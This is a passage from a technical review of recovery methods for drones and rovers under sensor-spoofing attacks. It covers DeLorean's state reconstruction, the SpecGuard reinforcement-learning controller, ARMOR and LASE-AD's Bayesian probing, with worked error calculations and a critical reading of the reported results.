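$$|A^N|\,\varepsilon_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} |A^{i-1}|\,\varepsilon_v$$

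Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest possible error in the stored state, $\varepsilon_v$ is the largest error the model adds at each step, and the vertical bars mean that every matrix entry is made positive. For position and velocity measured once a second, as in the earlier car example,

$$A^N = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & N \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

so a stored velocity that is wrong by 0.2 metres per second adds 6 metres to the position error after 30 seconds, on top of the 22.5.

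Prediction must continue after the alarm until the spoofing ends, so Kong and colleagues treat the window and the recovery as sharing one error allowance. If a drone can tolerate a position error of 10 metres, an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² uses up this allowance in 20 seconds. A roll-forward that starts from a state 15.5 seconds old leaves only 4.5 seconds for recovery. Faster detection therefore gives the drone more time to land safely, even with the same motion model.

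Kong and colleagues showed the effect on a small Lego vehicle, which a PID controller kept straight by matching the speeds of its two front wheels. They falsified one wheel's speed reading and started the recovery a second later. Without recovery, that wheel stopped and the vehicle kept turning. With recovery, the wheel speeds were almost equal at first, then slowly diverged as the prediction error grew.

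DeLorean's window can also store false states even when it is longer than the detection delay. In one test on a simulated quadcopter with 15.5-second windows, Dash and colleagues began a gradually increasing attack at 10 seconds, and the detector raised the alarm 15 seconds later. The first window had already closed at 15.5 seconds with no alarm, so DeLorean saved it as trustworthy, although its last 5.5 seconds came after the attack had started.

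Kong and colleagues' method avoids this by trusting only states older than the longest expected detection delay. DeLorean could do something similar by rolling forward from the start of the saved window instead of the end. The roll-forward would then cover 15.5 to 31 seconds, and the same acceleration error would put the position 6 to 24 metres off. Zhang and colleagues propose a shorter roll-forward for detectors that can estimate when the attack began, because every state before that moment is usable. The start of an attack is easy to estimate when it causes a sudden jump, but a slow drift has no clear starting point.

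### Whether the diagnosis can see a slow drift

The gradual attack moved the quadcopter 3.28 metres off its path before the detector raised an alarm. DeLorean still recovered and held the altitude at 20 metres, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the small error in the stored states. It also recovered from an intermittent attack that caused a deviation of 2.1 metres, and from a random attack that the detector caught within one window. They report 100% success against stealthy attacks from these experiments. That seems generous, because an attacker who avoids the alarm for longer can corrupt the stored states more.

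It's also unclear how the diagnosis contributed. The quadcopter's thresholds for a change in position were 3.3, 3.7 and 4.5 metres along its three axes. The 3.28-metre error built up over 15 seconds, and would have been below all three thresholds even if it had occurred in a single step. Dash and colleagues give diagnosis rates for attacks with large errors but not for these stealthy ones.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example shifts the GPS position by only 1 metre per second. The drone moves 2 metres per second, so the GPS position changes by 3 metres each second, below the threshold of 3.4. After 20 seconds the reported position is 20 metres wrong, but no change has exceeded the threshold. PID-Piper's detector may well raise an alarm by then, because its running total adds up small discrepancies. But the diagnosis would find no spoofed sensor, so DeLorean would dismiss the alarm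 as false, under the same rule that suppresses false alarms caused by wind.

DeLorean's published rule can't detect a slow drift. The high diagnosis rates don't show that it can, because the GPS errors in those tests began at 5 metres, above nearly all of the vehicles' thresholds for horizontal position. Comparing GPS with a prediction over a longer period would reveal the accumulated error, although a simple comparison with predictions did worse than DeLorean's rule in the tests. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) proposes a deliberate manoeuvre that makes a false sensor easier to identify.

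### The need for a clean start and open space

DeLorean also assumes that nobody spoofs the vehicle at its starting point, because it needs trustworthy states to roll forward from, and strictly a complete window of them. In the Pixhawk flight, the first attack began after 5 seconds, when a 15.5-second window that started with the mission would have been a third full. Either the recording must have begun on the ground or the program used a partial window.

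It is reasonable to assume that a flight starts free of interference when the attacker has a small transmitter beside the route. The assumption fails in regions such as the Strait of Hormuz, where interference can cover a drone's whole flight. An operator there could enter the drone's surveyed launch position by hand, but the drone would then have to rely on predictions for the entire mission.

Dash and colleagues also assume that the route contains no obstacles, and suggest adding separate collision avoidance where it does. This would work if the drone detects obstacles with an intact camera or laser scanner. Avoiding obstacles marked on a map would not be safe, because the drone would have to know its position accurately. A 10-metre error that is harmless over a field can put the drone inside a building when it flies along a street. The tests measured where the vehicle finished, so a route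 through a building could still have counted as a success.

### What changes with a learned controller

All these vehicles used conventional PID controllers in normal operation. During an attack, DeLorean switched to a recovery controller. This appears to have been the linear-quadratic regulator of Zhang and colleagues, since the two methods' results are identical when all five sensor types are spoofed. The only learned part was the neural network in PID-Piper's detector.

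DeLorean's reconstruction should also work with a learned controller, because its motion model takes thrust and rotor commands as input regardless of whether a PID controller or a neural network produced them. Software sensors lack this advantage because their model includes the controller. DeLorean's detector, however, would need a new network that imitates the learned controller.

DeLorean's tests used a dedicated recovery controller. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, calls this approach "deep" recovery and calls recovery without such a controller "shallow". In a vehicle with a learned controller, deep recovery would replace that controller during the attack, so its sensitivity to errors in the rebuilt state wouldn't matter until it took over again. Until then, the vehicle would also lose any advantage the learned controller had over a conventional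 one.

With shallow recovery, the network would keep controlling the vehicle, using the combined state as input. In the example, its position input would jump from 110 metres back to about 82 in one step when recovery began. A network trained on smooth flights has never received such an input, and one with a memory would still retain information from the false positions. When the spoofing stopped and GPS returned, the position would jump again by the prediction's accumulated error. Engineers could include such jumps in the training, but DeLorean's experiments didn't test this. DeLorean's success rate was also lower in a later comparison in *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024).

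## SpecGuard: a reinforcement-learning controller that acts on reconstructed states

DeLorean was designed for routes without obstacles. SpecGuard, a later system from the same research group, reconstructs the state as DeLorean does but passes it to a neural network trained to obey flight rules, such as a minimum altitude or a safe distance from obstacles. It is the first defence described here that gives a reconstructed state to a learned controller.

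Dash and colleagues illustrate the need for such rules with a simulated drone that circled at 30 metres and used an earlier recovery method called fault-tolerant control (FTC). When they falsified the GPS position, FTC prevented a crash but let the drone cross a geofence, the virtual boundary around its permitted area. When they falsified the gyroscope readings instead, the drone sank to 15 metres, 10 metres below its minimum altitude.

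### Six moves and twelve rules

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. After each action, the network receives a numerical reward, and training gradually adjusts its weights so that its actions bring more reward. The resulting mapping from states to actions is called a policy.

SpecGuard's policy takes 12 numbers as input, three each for position, velocity, acceleration and orientation. It chooses one of six moves: forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down. Each move is the smallest adjustment the vehicle can make. SpecGuard converts the move into a target velocity and orientation, and the autopilot (PX4 or ArduPilot) calculates the thrust.

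The earlier bound on command error is useless for this kind of controller, because a tiny change in the state can switch the output to a different move. But a single wrong move does little harm, and the policy can reverse it at the next step if its input is roughly right.

None of the 12 numbers gives the distance to an obstacle. The paper's appendix describes a network with 24 inputs, so the published list may be incomplete. Obstacles could also influence the choice of move through the selection formula, which multiplies the policy's preference for each move by that move's reward.

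The 12 flight rules come from settings in the two autopilots. Dash and colleagues wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Two of the rules are

$$G(\text{altitude} > 10), \qquad F_{[t_1,\,t_2]}(\text{distance to waypoint} < 5)$$

$G$ means a condition must always hold, and $F$ means it must hold at some moment, here between $t_1$ and $t_2$. Other rules keep the drone within 10 metres of its route, at least 5 metres from obstacles, below 20 metres in altitude, and at a speed between 5 and 12 metres per second. Only seven of the rules apply to a rover.

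A simple reward would be 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it. A drone at 10.1 metres would then earn as much as one at 15 metres, so the network would get no warning before it broke the rule. SpecGuard uses a graded reward instead. For an altitude $h$ in metres and the minimum of 10, it is

$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-k(h-10)}} & \text{if } h > 10 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } h < 10 \end{cases}$$

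The constant $k$ sets how quickly the drone's reward changes. With $k = 0.5$, for example, the reward is 0.88 at 14 metres, 0.62 at 11 metres and zero at 9 metres.

The obstacle reward is 1 beyond 5 metres and negative at shorter distances. If its constant is 1, the reward is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres. The total reward is the sum over all the rules, so the network can set aside one goal to protect another. For example, if an obstacle is 2 metres ahead on the drone's route, swerving 6 metres sideways lowers the reward for staying near the route by about 0.11 (again with $k = 0.5$) but raises the obstacle reward by 1.9.

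Unlike a safety filter, this sum gives no guarantee, because SpecGuard's policy has only learned that unsafe moves usually earn less.

As printed, the formulas for landing speed, take-off speed and loiter radius reward the vehicle for breaking the rules. These are probably misprints, because the trained policy broke no rules in simulated missions without attacks. In the same test, which used 500 missions for each combination of reward and controller version, policies trained with the simple reward had a violation rate of about 25%.

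### Training on reconstructed states

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, which includes no attacks, the policy learns how the vehicle moves and how to obey the rules while the simulator randomly varies wind, thrust, drag and friction.

In the second phase, adversarial training, another network called the attack agent learns to make SpecGuard fail. It chooses which sensor to falsify, by how much and for how long. Its inputs are SpecGuard's actions, the vehicle's state and the errors it has already added. Its reward increases if it disrupts the mission, stays undetected or attacks at a difficult moment, such as when obstacles are nearby. The two networks train in turn, each while the other is held fixed, until their average rewards barely change. Dash and colleagues treat this as a sign that both policies are optimal, but rewards can also level off when training gets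 stuck.

Without reconstruction, the attack agent would have too many possibilities to explore. GPS spoofing can shift the position by up to 50 metres in either direction along each of three axes. In steps of 1 metre, that gives $101^3$, or about a million, combinations for every phase of flight, for GPS alone. If reconstruction kept the error within 3 metres, there would be $7^3 = 343$. A network doesn't need to train on every combination, but the smaller range is much easier to cover.

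In the appendix, Dash and colleagues compare DeLorean's reconstruction with two other ways of limiting the error. One is the autopilot's normal sensor fusion. The other is denoising, which uses a neural network to filter false values out of the readings. The next table converts the reported mean squared errors into typical errors, assuming the units are metres and degrees.

| Method | Position error | Orientation error |
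|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | 4.3 m | 2.9° |
| Denoising | 3.2 m | 2.1° |
| Reconstruction | 1.8 m | 1.1° |

The paper reports that reconstruction has a third of the squared error of the alternatives. In metres, its position error is a little over half that of denoising. The comparison used only ten missions, all with overt attacks on GPS and the gyroscope.

The error in a reconstructed position also grows with time, so it can exceed the typical 1.8 metres. With the acceleration error used in earlier examples, it would do so after about 8.5 seconds. A long attack could therefore expose the policy to larger errors than those in its training.

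Still, SpecGuard's policy has at least practised with rebuilt states, unlike a network trained only on accurate ones.

To test the value of reconstruction, Dash and colleagues trained another policy under attack without reconstructing states. In 1,200 missions, its violation rate was 67.9%, compared with 13.5% for the full system, and it recovered about half as often. They attribute this to the policy not generalising to the variety of attacks. Their description does not make clear whether this policy still received reconstructed states in flight. If it didn't, some of the failures came from worse inputs rather than worse training.

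### Always in control, or only after an alarm

Dash and colleagues built two versions of SpecGuard. One replaces the vehicle's normal controller for the whole mission, while the other takes over only after an alarm and hands control back when the detector indicates that the attack has ended. They tested each version in 2,400 simulated missions, with 400 attacks on each of six sensor types: GPS, optical flow (which measures motion with a camera), gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer.

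| Measure | Always in control | Activated by an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training until the reward levelled off | About 20 hours | About 5 hours |
| Violation rate, overt attacks | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Violation rate, stealthy attacks | 18.66% | 14.83% |

The violation rate is the share of intended rule violations that occurred. Without any defence, every attack made the vehicle break a rule, so the rate was 100%.

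The alarm-activated version trained faster because it didn't have to learn normal flight. After an alarm, it also brought the vehicle back within the rules in about a third of the time. The difference under overt attacks could easily be due to chance. If half of each version's missions had overt attacks, which fits the published percentages, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. The 3.8-point difference under stealthy attacks is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real.

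After this test, Dash and colleagues used only the alarm-activated version. Their recovery rates, comparisons with other methods and real-vehicle tests therefore apply to a vehicle that a conventional controller steers until the alarm goes off. The version they dropped more closely matches a vehicle whose main controller is a neural network. It flew without violations when there was no attack and prevented every collision and geofence breach under attack, but they published no recovery rate for it.

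That version would still need an alarm and a diagnosis to start the reconstruction. SpecGuard uses PID-Piper's detector, which checks a PID controller's command, so the PID controller would have to keep running in the background unless an engineer retrained the detector.

### Six recovery methods among buildings and trees

The full evaluation covered more than 18,000 missions of one to five minutes in AirSim, Microsoft's vehicle simulator. The ten simulated environments included suburbs, narrow city streets, parks, a factory and a coastline, with obstacles such as trees, power lines and construction cranes. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its last waypoint without crashing or stalling.

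Dash and colleagues compared SpecGuard with software sensors, PID-Piper, DeLorean, FTC and UnRocker. FTC also uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but without SpecGuard's rules or reconstruction. UnRocker is the denoising method from the error comparison. They tested each method on 1,200 missions with overt attacks and 1,200 with stealthy ones.

Under overt attacks, SpecGuard's violation rate was 13.5% and its recovery rate 92.1%. The other five had violation rates of roughly 66% to 79% and recovery rates of 37.5% to 46%. DeLorean and UnRocker did best among them, with recovery rates of about 46%. The results under stealthy attacks were more varied:

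| Method | Violation rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 14.83% | 90.41% |
| DeLorean | 69.5% | 43% |
| PID-Piper | 70% | 39.75% |
| Software sensors | 81% | 35% |
| UnRocker | 86% | 17% |
| FTC | 90% | 17% |

UnRocker and FTC fell furthest because they are designed to ignore small disturbances such as noise, and a stealthy attack can look like noise.

A vehicle can break a rule during a recovery that counts as successful. Under overt attacks, SpecGuard failed to recover in 7.9% of missions, but its violation rate was 13.5%. If each mission counted for at most one violation, the vehicle broke a rule and still reached its destination in at least 5.6% of missions.

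None of SpecGuard's failures was a collision. In the two failures the paper describes, obstacles surrounded the destination and the GPS attack was still going on. The policy kept its distance from the obstacles, so the drone landed 7 metres from its target and the rover stopped 8.2 metres away, both within the 10 metres allowed by DeLorean's test.

The paper also gives violation rates of at most 3.33% for attacks on each sensor type. These are probably shares of all missions, because six per-attack rates that low could not average 13.5%. Each sensor type received a sixth of the attacks, so a figure of 3.33% would mean that about 20% of the attacks on that sensor type caused a violation. Attacks on the barometer caused no violations, because the vehicle could get its altitude from other sensors.

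SpecGuard also worked in surroundings it hadn't trained in. A policy trained in suburbs and tested among high-rise buildings had violation rates of 14.6% under overt attacks and 16.7% under stealthy ones. It avoided collisions but sometimes cut corners too close to buildings. A policy trained among high-rise buildings and tested in suburbs had rates of 12.1% and 14.8%, and the drone sometimes broke its altitude limits while avoiding trees.

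### Why DeLorean's success rate fell by half

Dash and colleagues reported that DeLorean succeeded in 93% of missions, and in 100% when the attack targeted a single type of sensor. In this comparison, which included only attacks on a single sensor type, it succeeded in about 46%.

Obstacles probably explain most of the drop. DeLorean's own tests had no obstacles, while 81% of its failed recoveries in the SpecGuard tests ended in collisions. These collisions ended about 44% of all its missions under overt attacks. If all of those vehicles had instead reached their destinations, DeLorean's success rate would have been about 90%. This is an upper limit, because some would no doubt have missed even without obstacles.

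The stricter distance limit also lowered the score, since a vehicle that stopped 8 metres from its target now failed. Any attacks that lasted until the end of the mission lowered it too, because they left no time for GPS to guide the vehicle back.

A fourth possible reason is that the comparison may have left out DeLorean's recovery controller. In the DeLorean paper, this controller replaced the PID controller during an attack, but the SpecGuard paper describes DeLorean as relying on the original controller. Dash and colleagues separately tested reconstruction with the original controller, and its recovery rate was 45.8%, almost exactly DeLorean's. The two setups weren't identical, however, because their violation rates, about 60% and 66%, differed by more than chance would normally produce in 1,200 missions.

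### How much the learned policy contributes

SpecGuard and DeLorean use the same reconstruction, so the difference between them should come from the controller. Replacing the original controller with the learned policy raised the recovery rate from 45.8% to 92.1%, a gain of 46 percentage points. The violation rates allow a fuller calculation, because Dash and colleagues measured them with each part removed:

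| | Original controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Without reconstruction | 100% | 67.9% |
| With reconstruction | 60.4% | 13.5% |

Together, the policy and reconstruction lowered the violation rate by 86.5 points. The policy accounts for 32 of these points if it is added first and 47 if it is added after reconstruction. On average, the policy accounts for about 40 points, slightly less than half, and reconstruction for the other 47. This split is approximate because it assumes that the policy in the upper row received no reconstructed states in flight.

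Even the 40 points can't all be credited to learning. Unlike the PID controller, the policy had trained under attack, had a reward that included the distance to obstacles, and could leave its route to avoid them. A conventional controller with good obstacle avoidance, or a safety filter of the kind described earlier, might have gained much of the same advantage from the same reconstructed states, but Dash and colleagues tested neither. FTC's poor scores also suggest that reinforcement learning by itself isn't enough.

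The lower row of the table is the most useful result for someone who already has a learned controller. It shows that a neural network trained on DeLorean's reconstructed states can steer using them and usually obey its rules. It doesn't show how a network trained only on accurate states would perform.

### Forty missions on real vehicles

Dash and colleagues installed SpecGuard on a Tarot 650 drone and an Aion R1 rover. They ran 20 missions of one to three minutes on each vehicle, ten with overt attacks and ten with stealthy ones. Neither vehicle crashed. The drone recovered in 18 missions and broke a rule in two, while the rover recovered in all 20 and broke a rule in one.

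In one mission, the rover drove straight with an obstacle along its right side. Without SpecGuard, false gyroscope readings made its heading swing between −10 and 30 degrees, and it hit the obstacle five seconds after the attack began. With SpecGuard, the rover stayed on course for the whole ten-second attack. SpecGuard's calculations increased the autopilot's processor time by about 14% on the rover and 15% on the drone, roughly twice the increase caused by DeLorean.

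Twenty missions per vehicle are too few to estimate recovery rates precisely. If the rover's true recovery rate is $p$, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $p^{20}$, which is 2.5% when $p$ is 0.83, so its perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. The drone's 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so its true violation rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. A crash rate of 7% would produce 40 missions without a crash about one time in twenty. These calculations assume that missions are independent, but the outcomes of repeated missions with the same vehicle and software are probably correlated.

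These results also don't show that SpecGuard is better than DeLorean on real vehicles, because the road and flight tests included no other recovery method. The claim that SpecGuard doubles the recovery rate comes entirely from simulation. DeLorean had recovered the same two models every time when one sensor type was spoofed, although with the looser 10-metre limit.

### False numbers instead of false signals

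Dash and colleagues carried out all these attacks, on both simulated and real vehicles, by adding offsets to the sensor readings in software, because real signal attacks are hard to stage. Each offset was constant or gradually rose or fell, within set limits.

For GPS, the limit was 50 metres. Dash and colleagues derived it for DeLorean by multiplying the 0.1 seconds between readings by the receiver's maximum speed of 500 metres per second. It restricts how far the GPS position can jump between two readings, but a spoofer who keeps adding to the error can move the position much further.

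Software attacks are also unrealistic in other ways. They start instantly, affect only the chosen type of sensor and leave the signal otherwise intact. The counterfeit GPS signals in Abrar and colleagues' field test needed several seconds to displace the real ones, and sound aimed at a gyroscope may also disturb the accelerometer beside it. However, few real attackers could control a false reading as precisely as software can. SpecGuard could therefore do better or worse against real signals than it did in these tests.

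The restriction to one type of sensor matters more. Dash and colleagues argue that attacking several sensors on a moving vehicle is difficult. In the DeLorean paper, however, they took such attacks seriously and cited an experiment in which other researchers used sound and magnetic signals to deceive a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer together. Dash and colleagues also ran 600 simulated missions with false GPS and gyroscope readings at the same time, and SpecGuard's violation rate rose to 24%. PID-Piper did far worse against two sensor types, but they did not test SpecGuard against three or more.

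SpecGuard also depends on the alarm and the diagnosis being right. Dash and colleagues used PID-Piper's detector and DeLorean's diagnosis, but didn't measure how often either was right in these missions. DeLorean's published rule would miss a slow drift, yet SpecGuard recovered from 90% of stealthy attacks. The program may do more than the published rule, or the attacks may not have been very slow.

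One of the Tarot flights supports the second explanation. A stealthy GPS attack lasted from 8 to 18 seconds into the mission, and SpecGuard kept the drone near its route. In the DeLorean tests, the same detector took up to 15 seconds to detect a small GPS error on this model of drone, so this 10-second attack, if equally subtle, probably ended before SpecGuard took over. The attack also started before DeLorean's first 15-second window could have closed, so the drone may have had no complete window of trusted states.

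The threat model excludes LiDAR and radar spoofing, as well as projected images that deceive a camera. Dash and colleagues argue that these attacks target driver-assistance systems in cars. But the autopilots' collision avoidance relies on rangefinders, which can use LiDAR, ultrasound or infrared light. Nobody falsified the rangefinder readings in these tests, and SpecGuard's record of no collisions depends on that. Because its policy gives up other goals to avoid an obstacle, an attacker might push the drone off its route by faking one. Hiding a real obstacle could cause a crash.

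Dash and colleagues have published SpecGuard's code, and the conference gave the paper an "Artifacts Available" badge. The badge means that other researchers can obtain the material, but it doesn't require anyone to have repeated the experiments.

### Replacing the rebuilt state with a learned one

The same group has since tried a different approach in *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025). They criticise adversarial training because it is resource-intensive and prepares a policy mainly for the attack patterns used in training. Reconstruction reduced the resources SpecGuard needed for this training but didn't remove either problem.

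ARMOR is a learned controller that flies the drone for the whole mission. During training, a network called the teacher encoder receives the vehicle's state and information that only a simulator can provide: which sensor is spoofed, by how much and for how long. It compresses these inputs into a short list of numbers, which the policy learns to use to fly. A second network, the student encoder, then learns to produce nearly the same list from the vehicle's recent state history alone. In flight, the student encoder replaces the teacher, so ARMOR needs no separate reconstruction step. The list also includes a measure of uncertainty, which lets the policy react differently when the history is ambiguous. SpecGuard's policy, by contrast, gets a single reconstructed state with no indication of how reliable it is.

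The disadvantage is that ARMOR's list doesn't contain a position in metres. An engineer can measure how far SpecGuard's rebuilt position is from the true one, or pass that position to a safety filter with an error limit. Doing either with ARMOR's list requires another program to convert it back into a physical state. Both systems protect only the controller's input, so neither can detect an attacker who changes the command after the policy has produced it, as Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) point out about ARMOR in *ASGARD*.

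## LASE-AD: identifying a false sensor by a deliberate movement

LASE-AD, which Andersson and Dán proposed in April 2026, continually updates the probability that each sensor is spoofed, whereas DeLorean and SpecGuard rely on a yes-or-no decision about each one. While the probability for a sensor stays near one half, LASE-AD briefly takes over from the controller and moves the vehicle in a way that should make a false sensor easier to recognise. The name stands for "Learning-Augmented State Estimation for Attack Detection", but the tested version contained no neural network.

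### From alarms to probabilities

LASE-AD starts with a graph that links each sensor to the parts of the state it helps to calculate. It treats a part of the state as false if any sensor linked to that part is spoofed. Andersson and Dán tested LASE-AD on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart's position is calculated from the readings of a wheel encoder and a camera, and its velocity from those of the encoder and an IMU.

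A cumulative-sum detector raises a separate alarm for each part. The pattern of alarms can distinguish a spoofed encoder from a spoofed camera, which an alarm for position alone can't. Suppose each of the three sensors has a 10% chance of being spoofed, and the detector misses 30% of false values and raises a false alarm on 5% of true ones. Suppose also that alarms go off for both position and velocity.

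If the encoder is spoofed, both parts are false, and the chance of two alarms is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If it isn't, each alarm needs its own cause, either another spoofed sensor or a false alarm. The chance of each is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.115$, and the chance of both is 0.0132. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{encoder spoofed}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.49}{0.1 \times 0.49 + 0.9 \times 0.0132} \approx 0.80$$

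The same calculation gives 20% each for the camera and the IMU. If only the position alarm had gone off, the camera would be at 51% and the encoder at 19%, because a spoofed encoder would probably have set off the velocity alarm too. (The full version also uses alarms for the pole's angle and rate of turn.)

Each result becomes the starting probability for the next step, 5 milliseconds later. A cumulative-sum alarm tends to stay on once it starts, so the detector's error rates can depend on whether the alarm was already on.

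The published update has no term for an attack starting or stopping. With the rates above, and a part of the state that depends on one sensor, every step without an alarm cuts the odds of spoofing to about a third. After three seconds without an alarm, it would take more than a second of continuous alarms to return the odds to where they were. The tested program reacted quickly, so it probably keeps the probabilities from getting too close to zero.

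### Choosing the command

A deliberate movement can help identify a false compass heading. Suppose a stationary rover's compass heading differs by 20 degrees from the heading calculated without the compass. If the rover drives 5 metres forwards, the two headings predict positions 1.7 metres apart, and GPS can show which prediction is correct. The PX4 drone autopilot already uses this effect. According to its documentation, the true heading becomes observable when the drone accelerates while using GPS. PX4 runs several small filters that each estimate the heading without the compass. If navigation fails after take-off, it can reset the heading from their combined result and stop using the compass.

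LASE-AD turns this into a calculation. It estimates the state once with all the sensors, $\hat{x}^0$, and once without the suspected one, $\hat{x}^1$. The motion model is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + g(x_k)\,u_k$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes by itself and $g$ how strongly the command $u$ acts in that state. For a given command, the two estimates predict readings that differ by

$$\Delta(u) = C\,[f(\hat{x}^1) - f(\hat{x}^0)] + C\,[g(\hat{x}^1) - g(\hat{x}^0)]\,u$$

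where $C$ converts states to readings. The program then solves

$$\max_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta(u)^{\top} P^{-1} \Delta(u)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad f(\hat{x}^0) + g(\hat{x}^0)u \in X_{\text{safe}}, \quad f(\hat{x}^1) + g(\hat{x}^1)u \in X_{\text{safe}}, \quad u \in U$$

$P$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, so a difference counts for more where the prediction is precise. The objective approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constraints keep the next state in the safe set $X_{\text{safe}}$ whichever estimate is right, and keep the command within the motors' range $U$. Because the objective is a square, it is largest at the edge of what the constraints allow, so the best probe is as forceful as they permit.

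Choosing commands to expose an attack is an older idea. Hosseinzadeh and Sinopoli (2021), in *Active Attack Detection and Control in Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it against attackers who block commands on their way to the motors, and tested it on a simulated irrigation channel.

After the probe, LASE-AD compares the next combined reading with both predictions. If the reading fits the all-sensor prediction better, the program raises the probability that the suspect sensor is spoofed. It does this because the combined reading includes the suspect's own value, and a false value fits the estimate it has already corrupted better than the estimate made without it. If the reading is five times as likely under the all-sensor prediction, a probability of 51% rises to 84%. When the suspect is not spoofed, the two estimates nearly coincide and the probability hardly changes.

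The comparison can give the wrong result when the evidence comes from other sensors. In the compass example, an unspoofed GPS position would match the prediction made without the compass. Under the published formula, that match would lower the probability that the compass is spoofed.

### What a movement can't reveal

If a command has the same effect in every state, the bracket that multiplies $u$ is zero, so the choice of command does not change the distance between the predictions. In the earlier car example, the plausible positions were 20 and 25 metres. A command that moves the car 3 metres forwards changes the predictions to 23 and 28 metres, which are still 5 metres apart.

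Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016), in *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, point out that this holds for all linear systems, because the defender knows the model and the commands and can subtract their effect. They propose changing the system's dynamics unpredictably instead. An attacker who can't follow the changes would reveal which sensors are false, and the vehicle would need only $s$-sparse observability instead of $2s$-sparse observability.

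This limit matters for GPS spoofing. A drone responds to its rotors in the same way wherever it is, so no manoeuvre of this kind can separate a constant GPS offset from the true position. A movement can still help if it changes what the receivers measure. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated an attack on 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide. Transmitters 5 kilometres away shifted every drone's GPS position by almost the same amount. The false signals reach each drone from a slightly different angle, while real satellites are too distant to cause such differences.

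In straight flight, the test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second windows, depending on the satellites' positions. When the formation turned at 5 degrees per second, the detection rate rose to between 47% and 86% with ordinary receivers, and to 100% with receivers that measured the signals' Doppler shift very precisely. The test shows that the transmitters are too close but doesn't give the true position, and a single drone can't use it.

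### When to probe

LASE-AD probes a sensor only while its probability of being spoofed lies between two thresholds. Andersson and Dán justify this with a simplified problem in which a program must decide at every step whether a sensor is spoofed, and can accept a penalty to run a more accurate test before deciding.

Suppose the ordinary test has the error rates used above, and the better one detects 90% of attacks with 2% false alarms. If the starting probability of an attack is 50%, the better test cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 17.5% to 6%. If it is 1%, the better test brings no benefit, because even after an alarm the sensor would probably not be spoofed. The LASE-AD paper proves that the probabilities at which the immediate benefit exceeds the cost form a single interval, and that the best long-term policy uses the better test throughout that interval and possibly beyond it.

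An automatic search set the actual thresholds. With a simulated attacker who started and stopped at random, the search produced a probing interval of 50% to 59%. Searching without attacks left practically no interval, so that version never probes. The random attacker had a 1% chance of stopping at each step, so the average attack lasted only half a second.

### Recalculating the state without the sensor

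Once the program flags a sensor, it also has to remove the errors the sensor has already caused. LASE-AD stores recent estimates and measurements in a fixed-length buffer. It reruns the EKF from the oldest stored estimate to the present, leaving out the flagged sensor. Unlike DeLorean's roll-forward, the rerun uses the other sensors' stored readings to correct the prediction at every step.

As with DeLorean, the stored starting state may already be false if the attack began early enough. The remaining sensors can correct it over time, but only the parts they measure.

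A vehicle can avoid the rerun by running several filters continuously, each with a different set of sensors. PX4 can do this for combinations of IMUs and magnetometers, and it selects the filter whose data are most consistent. Its developers ran four filters on a common flight-controller chip with acceptable load. Each additional combination needs another filter, whereas LASE-AD calculates an alternative only when it needs one.

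### Balancing a pole under attack

Each run of the cart-pole test lasted 10 simulated seconds. A linear-quadratic regulator pushed the cart left or right to keep the pole upright, and a run failed if the pole tilted by more than 90 degrees. The encoder measured the cart's position and velocity, the camera measured the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the IMU measured the cart's acceleration and the pole's rate of turn.

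All the attacks added constant errors. The encoder's position and velocity were both 0.5 too high, the IMU's rate of turn was 0.9 radians per second too high, and the camera's pole angle was 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) too high. The IMU's acceleration and the camera's position had smaller errors.

| Attack | Encoder | IMU | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.5 seconds or longer | – | – |
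| Two sensors, overlapping | 3 to 6 s | 4 to 7 s | – |
| Three sensors in turn | 3 to 4 s | 4 to 6 s | 6 to 7 s |

Andersson and Dán compared LASE-AD with five alternatives that used the same controller. One had no defence. Another ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on prediction, with the advantage that it was given the time when the attack ended. The other three were versions of WoLF, a filter from *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) that gives suspicious readings less weight.

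As *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) explains, WoLF multiplies a reading's log-likelihood by a squared weight $W^2$. For Gaussian noise, this is the same as dividing the reading's variance by $W^2$. In the earlier GPS example, a $W^2$ of 0.1 would raise the variance from 4 to 40 and lower the gain from 0.2 to 0.024. WoLF doesn't identify which sensor is false, and it assumes a single most likely state, so it can't represent two competing explanations.

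Every method kept the pole up without an attack, and some of the alternatives also did so during the half-second attack. In every longer attack, all five alternatives failed in all 50 runs. Both versions of LASE-AD had much lower failure rates, and the version that probed did better, especially when several sensors were spoofed. Without an attack, LASE-AD's control error was no larger than that of the alternatives. The error increased when several sensors were spoofed, partly because the cart then had fewer sensors and noisier estimates.

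Probing helped when the encoder and IMU attacks overlapped. After the encoder attack ended at 6 seconds, the version without probing still assigned a high probability to encoder spoofing, because the continuing IMU attack set off some of the same alarms. The version with probing lowered that probability sooner.

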